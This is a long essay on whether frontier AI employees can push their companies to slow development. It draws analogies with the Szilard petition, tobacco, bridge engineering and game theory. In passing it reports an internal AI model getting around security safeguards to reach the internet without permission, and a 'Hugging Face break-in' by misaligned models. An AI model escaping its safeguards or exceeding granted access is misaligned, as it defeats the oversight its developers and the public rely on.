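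The government did hear from scientists, but mostly from those it had chosen. On 16 June a panel of Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, said it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The panel gave this advice in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), even though it also said there, correctly, that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems.

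Leo Szilard, who had served on Franck's committee, then tried to reach President Truman directly. He had helped start the project by drafting Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. In an early version of his petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, he asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war. He sent a copy to colleagues at other sites with a letter, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, arguing that scientists who kept silent would have less excuse than Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis.

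The early version won 59 signatures in Chicago. To broaden its support, Szilard dropped his demand that the bomb not be used. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the first nuclear test. In it, he asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. If that happened, he asked Truman to make the decision himself, taking his moral responsibilities into account. Szilard and 69 others signed, a net gain of 11 names over the early version.

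The petition did less well elsewhere. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, at least 67 people signed a version that asked for a demonstration before unrestricted use. Military officers then stopped its circulation because it implied that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to collect signatures. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest describes signing the petition at Oak Ridge as a young chemist. Decades later he counted about 152 signatures on three petitions in the government's files, but only 67 on the final Chicago version. Many other workers had no chance to sign because secrecy rules kept them from knowing they were building a bomb.

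Colleagues pressed Szilard to use official channels, and he reluctantly gave the petition to Compton on 19 July. Compton sent it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who forwarded it to Groves on 25 July. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still abroad, and Stimson's assistant put it in a secret file. The United States bombed Hiroshima five days later. In a 1946 memorandum, a War Department officer explained that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had been able to express their views through the panel. Gest found no evidence that Truman saw the petition.

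Nichols also reported a poll of the Chicago scientists. About 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. Another 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender before full use. Nichols later added these figures and wrote that 61% had favoured using the bomb in a military setting. But one could as easily add the 46% to the 26% who wanted a demonstration in the United States, and get 72% in favour of a demonstration first. The Pacing the Frontier signers also wanted different things, and someone could combine their views just as selectively. Employees who want to send a message through their managers should probably publish it as well.

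Szilard seems to have reached the same conclusion. In a satirical story he wrote after the war, he is tried as a war criminal and offers the petition in his defence. The prosecutor objects that he should have known better than to send it through Groves.

The government kept the petition classified until 1958. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's text, found two official lists that mark each signer as "Important" or "Not Important", and he suspects that officials used them to retaliate. Few signers continued in weapons work, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Many could not get security clearance, and others still objected to the weapons.

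### How AI staff differ from the atomic scientists

Anyone can read the AI workers' petition online, so no general can file it away. The workers can also choose whether to take a request to their employer or to the government. An OpenAI engineer, for example, can ask Sam Altman for some changes and Congress for others. Szilard lacked that choice because, although a private university, the University of Chicago, ran his laboratory under contract, the government controlled the bomb project, and his employer could not give him what he wanted.

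AI staff may also be able to object at a better time. When Szilard circulated his final text, the Army had already tested a bomb and no longer depended on most of the signers. Rotblat left while the project still needed physicists, but he left alone. Frontier companies still need their researchers, although Mowshowitz expects AI employees to lose leverage over time. Employees who wait to object until the danger is obvious might find, as the Chicago scientists did, that their employer no longer needs them.

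The danger also arises at a different point. A bomb does nothing until somebody decides to use it, so it made sense for Szilard to help build one and then oppose dropping it on a city. A misaligned superintelligence could do harm before anyone decided to release it, perhaps during a test, as happened on a much smaller scale at Hugging Face. An AI researcher who objects only to how the company uses the finished system may therefore object too late. The comparison with the bomb may make AI look easier to control than it is. It is also unfair to AI staff's intentions, because the physicists knew they were making something designed to kill people, and AI staff are not.

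### Are AI workers like tobacco workers?

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller prefers to compare AI companies with the tobacco industry, which doesn't have the atomic scientists' excuse of having begun their work in response to Hitler. In an online debate, he argued that people typically direct moral judgements at other people, not just at actions or abstract forces such as competition. He thinks that if critics say an industry might kill everyone's children but stay on friendly terms with its staff, the public will assume the critics don't mean it. He wants critics to condemn and ostracise people who build advanced AI, including safety staff, and to forgive those who leave and expose what they saw.

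Drake Thomas, who works on capabilities at Anthropic, disagreed. He described most AI staff as somewhere between unremarkable people with a vague story about doing good and deeply principled people trying to improve the world. He thought working at an AI lab shows less of a flaw in moral character than working for a tobacco company, even though AI could do far more damage. Miller called this special pleading. He said that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, whereas superintelligence could kill 8 billion. He argued that AI staff feel morally superior mainly because society has spent decades stigmatising tobacco.

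Miller's comparison of the death tolls depends heavily on how likely AI is to kill everyone. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, as many as smoking would cause in a century at the current rate. At one in a million, the estimate a reader attributed to Joshua Achiam, there would be 8,000 expected deaths, as many as tobacco causes in about nine hours.

Even if Miller is right about the size of the harm, that doesn't settle how much blame the workers deserve. A careful driver who kills a family when a tyre bursts deserves less blame than a poisoner who fails to kill anyone. Thomas accepted that a typical AI job has worse expected consequences than a tobacco job, and that someone who shared Miller's beliefs and took a typical AI job anyway would show worse character than a tobacco worker. But he thought it wrong to judge people by a calculation whose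 premises they reject.

Another participant replied that ignorance is not a full excuse, because someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a scam still owes something to its victims. Thomas conceded that negligence or wilful ignorance may be the main moral failing of many AI staff, but thought most people in their place would share it. The other participant answered that most people never take jobs with so much power over everyone else.

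That answer seems right. People should check their beliefs more carefully when being wrong would do more damage, just as someone who stores dynamite should take more care than someone who stores paint. A larger possible harm therefore raises the standard of care and so affects blame, but it does not make a careless engineer as bad as a deliberate killer.

Thomas himself can't plead ignorance and doesn't try to. He believes his work reduces the risk of extinction overall, but he gave around a 25% chance that it is a horrible mistake and immensely harmful. That estimate is candid, but it falls well short of the overwhelming evidence of net benefit that Saunders asks for.

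In 2006 an American federal judge found that the major cigarette companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades. By contrast, the leaders of several AI companies have openly warned that their technology could be catastrophic. Their employees are therefore less complicit in deceit than tobacco workers were, but they also have a harder time claiming that they weren't warned.

Stigma might be a bad tactic even if some AI staff deserve it. An OpenAI alignment researcher said that such attacks made them less willing to talk to their attackers. Another critic warned that calling people evil closes off communication. This critic proposed calling the work evil but not everyone who does it, which would make it easier for an engineer to change their mind. Miller replied that a decade of open communication had not worked. But shame works best on people who care what others think of them,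 so it could drive out the employees most likely to object to an unsafe release.

### Would engineers open this bridge?

Nate Soares compares AI developers with engineers. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed about it as much as they do about AI. He added that the bridge's engineers would not begin a joint statement by saying that it could lead to dramatically better commutes. He said that any mature field of engineering that puts lives at risk would consider the petitioners' response "laughably negligent".

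Under American rules, highway bridges are designed so that the chance of the load exceeding a main beam's strength over 75 years is roughly 2 in 10,000. Soares said the more optimistic AI experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20%. The low end of that range is a hundred times the figure for the beam, and the destruction of civilisation would kill far more people than a bridge collapse.

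Bridge engineers can calculate their figure because they have tested a great deal of steel and concrete, whereas estimates of AI risk are mostly guesses. This difference strengthens Soares's argument more than it weakens it, because an engineer who could only guess whether a bridge would stand should not let anyone drive across it.

Competition between AI companies is a bigger problem for the comparison with engineering. Closing a dangerous bridge protects everyone who would have crossed it, but if Anthropic closed its project, the public would still face the risk from OpenAI's. A public authority also normally makes the decision to close a bridge. The comparison therefore supports giving a regulator the power to stop every company more than it supports any one engineer resigning.

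Individual engineers do have duties, however. The US National Society of Professional Engineers' *Code of Ethics for Engineers* requires them to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If overruling an engineer's judgement endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". Engineers must also keep their employers' information confidential, unless the law or the code authorises or requires them to reveal it.

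This rule is stricter than De George's view that engineers must report their concerns to managers but need not insist. It also suggests that worried AI staff should press both their employer and the government, since an engineer who has been overruled about a threat to life has to tell both. An AI researcher trying to follow the rule would have trouble finding an authority that could stop a training run.

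### Why AI researchers have no licence

AI researchers don't need a licence to train a model, even one they think might kill everyone. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) argues that the core of the problem with AI is the engineers who make it, and proposes licensing them as states license doctors. According to an article in Lawfare, this would involve accredited degrees, mandatory licences, codes of conduct written by independent bodies, and penalties for breaking those codes, including loss of the licence. A witness mentioned Sharma's idea at a Senate subcommittee hearing, according to a Fordham University blog.

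Several factors probably explain why no such system exists. AI researchers come from mathematics, physics and many other fields, and some have no relevant degree. Software engineers, whose work is closest to theirs, have shown little interest in licences. American engineers could take a licensing exam in software from 2013, but only 81 candidates sat it before the organisers dropped it in 2019. Even in traditional engineering, most US states exempt people who design products for a manufacturer from licensing. In this respect, an AI company's staff are more like a carmaker's designers than like the engineer who approves a public bridge.

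A licence also normally shows that its holder knows how to do the job safely. Examiners could test whether an AI engineer knows how to check a hiring tool for racial bias, one of the harms that concern Sharma, but they could not yet test whether someone knows how to align a superintelligence, because nobody does. A licensing board could respond by forbidding licence holders to build one, but companies would fight that rule much harder than an exam. They might also challenge it under antitrust law, as happened with NSPE's ban on competitive bidding, which was struck down in 1978. A licensing law passed by Congress would be much safer from such a challenge.

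Despite these difficulties, licensing could make an individual's refusal more effective. In Williams's story, George hesitates to refuse the weapons job because a less scrupulous chemist will take it. If every qualified chemist risked losing their licence for taking the job, he would be much harder to replace. Similarly, suppose the law required a licensed engineer to approve each large training run, and forbade approval until the developer had passed certain safety tests. A company could still fire an engineer who refused to sign, but the replacement would have the same duty. It could also move the work to a country without such a law, though moving data centres and thousands of employees would be slow, expensive and hard to hide.

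## Can one company slow down alone?

A licensing law would bind every American AI company at once, but Congress hasn't passed one. An employee who wants a slowdown now has to ask whether her company could slow down alone. If it can't, she should press Congress for a law. If it can, she has much less reason to wait for one. People who work on AI disagree about this, partly because they disagree about how dangerous the race is.

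### Three payoff tables

Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. The illustrative numbers below show what each outcome is worth to your company, and the rival faces the same numbers. In all three tables, each company gets 10 if both slow down, and a company that slows down alone gets 2.

In the first table, racing is only mildly dangerous, so a company that races alone gets 12.

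| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You slow** | 10 | 2 |
| **You race** | 12 | 4 |

Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to race or slow down. If its rival slows down, a company gets 12 points by racing and 10 by slowing down. If its rival races, it gets 4 by racing and 2 by slowing down. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 4 when they could have had 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each company gains by breaking its promise, but a law could. If the government imposed a fine worth 3 points on any company that raced, a company would get 9 by racing against a rival that slowed down and 1 by racing against a rival that raced. Slowing down would be better in both cases, so both companies would do it.

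Now suppose racing alone is dangerous enough that it pays only 7.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You slow** | 10 | 2 |
| **You race** | 7 | 4 |

Your best choice is now to do whatever your rival does. This is an assurance game, the same as the stag hunt that Carlsmith describes. On these numbers, slowing is the better choice if you think there is more than a 40% chance that your rival will slow too. Inspectors who can confirm what each company is doing might be enough to get both to slow, even without fines. Visibly slowing first might also be enough, because a rival that sees you have slowed gets 10 if it slows too and only 7 if it races. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival would take advantage of you by continuing to race.

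In the last table, the danger is so great that racing alone pays 3 and both racing pays 1.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You slow** | 10 | 2 |
| **You race** | 3 | 1 |

Here a company does better by slowing down, whatever its rival does. Game theorists sometimes call this a harmony game.

An employee who thinks her company is in a prisoner's dilemma should mainly press for a law. If she thinks it is in an assurance game, she could ask her employer to promise to slow down if its rivals do, and to let inspectors check that it does. If she thinks the last table is right, she should ask her employer to slow down now.

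An engineer and her employer may assign different payoffs to the same outcomes, even if they agree about the odds. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing beats slowing by 2 points whatever the rival does. Suppose those figures leave out the risk of catastrophe, and that racing raises it by one percentage point. Slowing down is then better if a catastrophe would mean a loss of more than 200 points, because 1% of 200 is 2. A company that cared only about its own business could never lose that much, since the best outcome in the table is worth only 12. But an engineer who also counts the lives of eight billion other people may think a catastrophe would be far worse than a 200-point loss.

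### Where people stand

The July petitioners wrote that intense competitive pressure keeps companies from slowing down alone, which Axios called "the classic prisoner's dilemma". The economist Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the leading American companies feel locked in such a dilemma with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China. He suggests an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, with a narrow antitrust exemption. The companies could then share safety practices, pay for outside testing and enforce coordinated delays.

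Some signers seem to have an assurance game in mind instead. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Someone who believes this has little reason to keep racing once a rival has stopped, but may still be afraid to stop first.

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving went further in August, arguing that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capability research at a frontier lab. "We are not in a Prisoners Dilemma," he wrote. He thinks the situation is now very dangerous, and that when one person or lab stops, it becomes easier and more socially acceptable for others to stop. He accepts that this conclusion is not obvious and depends on how great the danger is. He would much prefer an industry agreement, or better still a federal law, and would most like an international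 treaty, but he fears these could take years and that there may not be enough time.

Irving's argument depends on his claim about making it easier for others, because great danger does not by itself make it rational to stop alone. In the last table, a company that stops alone still gets 2, but it would probably get less if its rival's race might kill everyone. If it gets only 0.5, it should race when its rival does, since it gets 1 by racing, and the game is an assurance game again. Stopping alone makes sense only if it appreciably lowers the danger, either because one fewer company is racing or because others follow. Stopping alone could even increase the danger if it lets a more reckless company take the lead.

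In August, Mowshowitz did not agree with Irving that the danger already justified one company stopping alone, but he said he was much less confident in his position than two weeks earlier. He also said he would not be willing to work on restarting capability development at OpenAI without much stronger assurances than the company had given in public.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, supports both voluntary steps and rules for everyone. He signed the July petition, and in September he wrote that racing ahead regardless of the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. He also expected developers to slow down voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'*.

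In November Pachocki proposed that developers commit not to cross common limits until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and is usually lower in more capable models. He acknowledged several problems, including that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses progress made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat. They point out that it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary English badly, and so look weaker than it is. They think the limits would do some good, but less than other proposals.

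If companies are in an assurance game, even an imperfect measure could help, since each needs only enough evidence to believe that the others have probably slowed down. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would have every reason to train the model without a Z.

### OpenAI's partial halts

OpenAI has slowed down alone several times. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused some model training. On 7 August it paused some internal work on Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

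On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described plans to secure the company's research environments, monitor more of its models' written reasoning and do more alignment research. TIME's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes another delay in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet without permission.

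These halts were partial, and progress at OpenAI seems to have continued. About three weeks after the August statement, the company revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, Axios reports.

The halts also don't seem to have driven customers away. Just over a week after Astra's release, people were using it so heavily that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). This is good evidence that a leading company can survive a pause of a few weeks, but not that it could survive a pause of a year. A company that is short of chips may also lose less by pausing, because it can use its training chips to serve customers.

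### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In his September essay, he wrote that the pauses proposed in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, though, he thought an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

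Two developments had persuaded him. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had alarmed him even though it did little damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that every frontier company should behave as if the incident had happened to it.

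But the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was admitting outside evaluators. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits on the rate of progress, and some of that would need government support. He also wanted democratic countries to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He therefore accepted much of the petitioners' view that a company can do little by itself.

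Sam Altman replied that focusing more on safety would have a downside, but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Shortly before the essay appeared, he had told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui notes that the companies might struggle to agree. In an interview described in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he also said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. If he means it, OpenAI should be willing to slow down even when its rivals don't. Elon Musk also responded favourably to Amodei, but his praise doesn't commit him to slowing down.

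### Anthropic's six-week delay

When Amodei announced the pretraining delay on 30 November, he said Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve its next model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He could extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

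The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). This assumes that Anthropic's other research and development continues during the delay, and the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Each day gained takes roughly two to three weeks of waiting. The gain is probably so small because researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, and a run that starts late can use them.

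If this estimate is right, the delay also sets Anthropic back very little in the race to dangerous capabilities. Amodei can't easily claim a large sacrifice, but no one can use this delay to show that slowing down alone would be ruinous. Anthropic could still lose sales if customers have to wait for its next product.

Anthropic is also trying to gain time by waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The AI Futures Project estimates that if this practice lasted throughout the period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The group expects this to delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation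 of white-collar work by three and a half to five, generously assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. These estimates are medians, and the group is very unsure of them.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new AI model, but shorter than the sum of all the waits because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that 126 days is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

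Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the 14-day wait is nowhere near enough. Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50. He now thinks the proposal is more like 85, and that the driver should stop. Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Even if each wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days.

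One company can also achieve only so much by waiting. Suppose Anthropic is a month ahead of OpenAI and stops for a year. If OpenAI doesn't slow down, it will reach the same capabilities a month after Anthropic would have, so the pause delays them by only a month. The delay might be a little longer if OpenAI had been copying Anthropic's methods. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, one company's pause can delay new capabilities by at most a few months unless its rivals also stop.

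### Have rivals followed?

No rival appears to have announced a matching delay by 5 December. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz reports no new OpenAI delay alongside it.

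Five days is too short to judge, and OpenAI had slowed parts of its own work months earlier. Two of the leading companies have now held back training within about four months, without a law requiring it. Irving would expect something like this if one company's restraint makes restraint easier for others. But OpenAI was responding to its own accidents, and Amodei gave his own reasons, so neither company was clearly following the other. Both also had selfish reasons to slow down. For example, a thief who copied Anthropic's weights would get a very expensive model for nothing, so better security is worth some delay even to a company that cares only about profit.

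A short, public delay could help show which game the companies are in. If rivals match it, the companies are probably in an assurance game. If rivals use the time to take Anthropic's customers and train faster, a prisoner's dilemma looks more likely. OpenAI's staff could ask their managers to match the 14-day wait, and the answer would give them some evidence of which game it is.

### Trust, staff and investors

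Even a delay that gains only 2 or 3 days could persuade a rival that Anthropic is serious. In the assurance game above, a company that sees a 30% chance of its rival slowing down will race, but at 50% it will slow down as well. A sacrifice is more convincing than a promise because a company that wasn't serious would be less willing to make it. This delay may be too small a sacrifice to convince anyone, though. In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so a rival could reasonably conclude that Anthropic won't go much further. Outside evaluators could at least confirm that Anthropic has put off the training run and is observing the 14-day wait.

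Some staff may leave a company that slows down, especially if they joined to build the most powerful models. If Anthropic moved 100 capability staff to alignment work and 20 of them left to do their old work for a rival, the industry would still have 80 fewer people doing capability work, but the rival would learn some of what the 20 knew. However, slowing down could help a company attract people who care about safety and keep people like Jacob Coxon.

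Investors may be harder to satisfy. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market depends on the belief that AI will transform the economy, and about a third of American wealth is invested in the same shares. A company that needs to raise billions every year can probably explain a six-week delay as prudent engineering, but a year's delay would be much harder to explain if a competitor were selling a better model. Lotz reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down for safety puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

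Anthropic has another reason to worry about falling behind, because Amodei wants it to influence the industry from the front. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a successful and responsible company leads others to copy its practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and adds in a footnote that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. In his commentary on the essay, Mowshowitz responds that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages others to race too, when it could set much the same example from second place. An employee who wants Anthropic to give up some of its lead can therefore cite Amodei's essay in support.

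### What about China?

The objection that China won't pause applies more to a slowdown by the whole American industry than to one by a single company. If Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI and stops while OpenAI keeps going, the American lead over China shrinks by at most two months. If every American company stops, China can catch up completely.

Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Losing six weeks of progress across the industry would use up between a ninth and a quarter of that lead. China's best open models trail by some months, and nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. Amodei still thinks the lead is long enough for reasonable precautions, and he also supports export controls to slow China down.

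A slowdown in the United States would probably slow Chinese companies too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) explains that Chinese companies would have worse American methods to steal and weaker American models to distil, which means using one model's answers to train another. If this effect is large, China would gain less than a month on the United States for each month that American companies waited. But Chinese companies also do their own research, so the gap would still shrink.

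Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. They want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, they would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing.

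Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which gives the two countries at least a way to start talking. But a company can't sign a treaty, so staff who believe that alignment will take many years to solve will eventually need their government's help, even if their employer agrees to everything they ask.

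## What employee pressure has achieved and what it costs

Technology workers have sometimes made managers change course. The most famous cases were at Google in 2018 and at OpenAI in 2023, though only the Google campaign was about restraint.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Most employees found out in early 2018. That April, employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology. About 4,000 people eventually signed the letter, roughly 5% of the staff of Google's parent company, and about a dozen resigned. Nine engineers also refused to build a security feature that Google needed to compete for more sensitive military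 work, and managers postponed the feature.

The staff won most of what they wanted within about two months. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told them the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

The protesters won less than it seemed. Google finished the contract and continued other military work, while the Pentagon gave Maven work to other companies, including Palantir. In February 2025, Google deleted the weapons pledge from its principles. The protesters had kept Google out of one kind of military work for less than seven years and had probably not slowed the Pentagon much.

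Google's managers had also become less tolerant of protest by then. In April 2024, employees held sit-ins at its offices in New York and California to protest Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract.

### OpenAI's staff bring back Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday evening, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered all of them jobs, unless the whole board resigned and reinstated him. Late the next day, OpenAI announced a deal to bring Altman back. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

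This campaign is the clearest example of staff overpowering the people who run an AI company. But they used that power against a board whose legal duty was to put humanity's interests ahead of investors'. They also stood to gain financially, since the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, whereas staff who ask for a slowdown would be putting the value of their own shares at risk.

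According to the employees' letter, the board had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. A walkout alone should not have frightened directors who believed that, but the employees were threatening to continue the same work at Microsoft. If the board had held firm, it would have lost its influence over the technology without slowing it.

### The Right to Warn letter

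OpenAI asked William Saunders and other departing staff to sign agreements that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. In May 2024, Piper (2024) revealed in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* that staff could not even acknowledge that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. After Piper's report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the terms. Within about a week the company began releasing former employees from those terms.

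The following month, 13 current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, and six of the 13 withheld their names. The risks they listed ran from entrenched inequality to human extinction, as VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reports, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. They asked AI companies to:

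1. stop using agreements that bar criticism about risks, and stop punishing such criticism by taking away people's equity;
2. give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
3. support a culture in which staff can criticise the company openly;
4. refrain from retaliating against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

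OpenAI had already backed down on the first request, and later that year it published a policy on how employees could raise concerns. No frontier company appears to have accepted the fourth request, which would require companies to tolerate some leaks. Congress and California's legislature took up the subject in 2025.

*The Open Letter*, published by CASMI, a Northwestern University centre for AI safety, describes expecting to learn about the dangers of AI and complains that the signers seemed more worried about a piece of paper. The complaint is fair if the signers meant to alarm the public. But a company can quickly release people from a contract, and the signers could hardly describe the dangers in detail while such contracts bound them.

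### Why some campaigns worked

The number of people involved explains little about whether employee pressure succeeds. The Maven signers were a smaller share of their company than the Anthropic staff who signed the July petition on its first day, and OpenAI's exit agreements began to collapse after one man refused to sign and a journalist published the terms. In the Maven and OpenAI cases, people asked managers for something specific that the managers could grant quickly and without giving up much.

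Suppose that managers care only about money. They should give way when:

cost of giving way < chance that staff carry out their threat × loss if they do

The Maven contract was initially worth at least $9 million to Google, whose parent company had revenue of about $110 billion the year before. If managers feared losing 20 engineers who would each cost $1 million to replace, dropping the contract made financial sense once they thought the chance of losing them was above 45%. The Nimbus protesters wanted Google to drop a far larger contract, and fewer colleagues joined them.

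A slowdown would be much more expensive. If a six-month delay cost a company $5 billion and a mass walkout would cost it $20 billion, managers should give way only if they thought the walkout more than 25% likely. OpenAI's staff could easily make a threat to walk out believable in 2023, because Microsoft was offering them the same work. Engineers who want AI to slow down can't rely on such an offer, because accepting it would only move the work to another company. They have to be willing to do something else, as Jacob Coxon was when he left before his Anthropic shares vested.

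Government is sometimes a better target than management. In April 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees and outside experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Both officials had legal authority over the plan. The next month, after talking to them, OpenAI said its nonprofit parent would stay in control. It completed a modified restructuring that October. The July petitioners also went to government, but they asked for international tools that no single official could grant.

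Warnings with no threat behind them can fail even when they are right. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. The New York Times reported this account, and House Democrats repeated it in a letter described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI paused some training and improved its monitoring only after the break-in.

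Companies can also quietly reverse a concession. Platformer describes a recurring pattern in which executives fund a safety or ethics team, lose enthusiasm as commercial incentives take over, and gradually cut its budget. After some members speak out, the company dissolves the group and announces that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Staff therefore gain more from a promise that outsiders can check than from a new team.

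### Should safety researchers ask the world to stop them?

Employees can try to change what people believe as well as what a company decides. In a 2025 online exchange, the critic who had complained of "alignmentwashing" argued that safety researchers who think the race should stop ought to say so whenever they speak publicly. Many already say that AI is risky, but the critic thought it would be quite different to say "please shut everyone down, including me" and explain that they carry on only because others are allowed to. Several elected officials had told the critic they noticed that nobody at the labs was saying this.

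The Google DeepMind safety researcher who had defended working from inside replied that a few more voices would add little. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, already speaks out, while the companies' chief executives do not. The researcher said he would be shocked if more than 50 of the labs' thousands of employees were willing to join him. He expected others to disagree publicly, so politicians would still see experts arguing.

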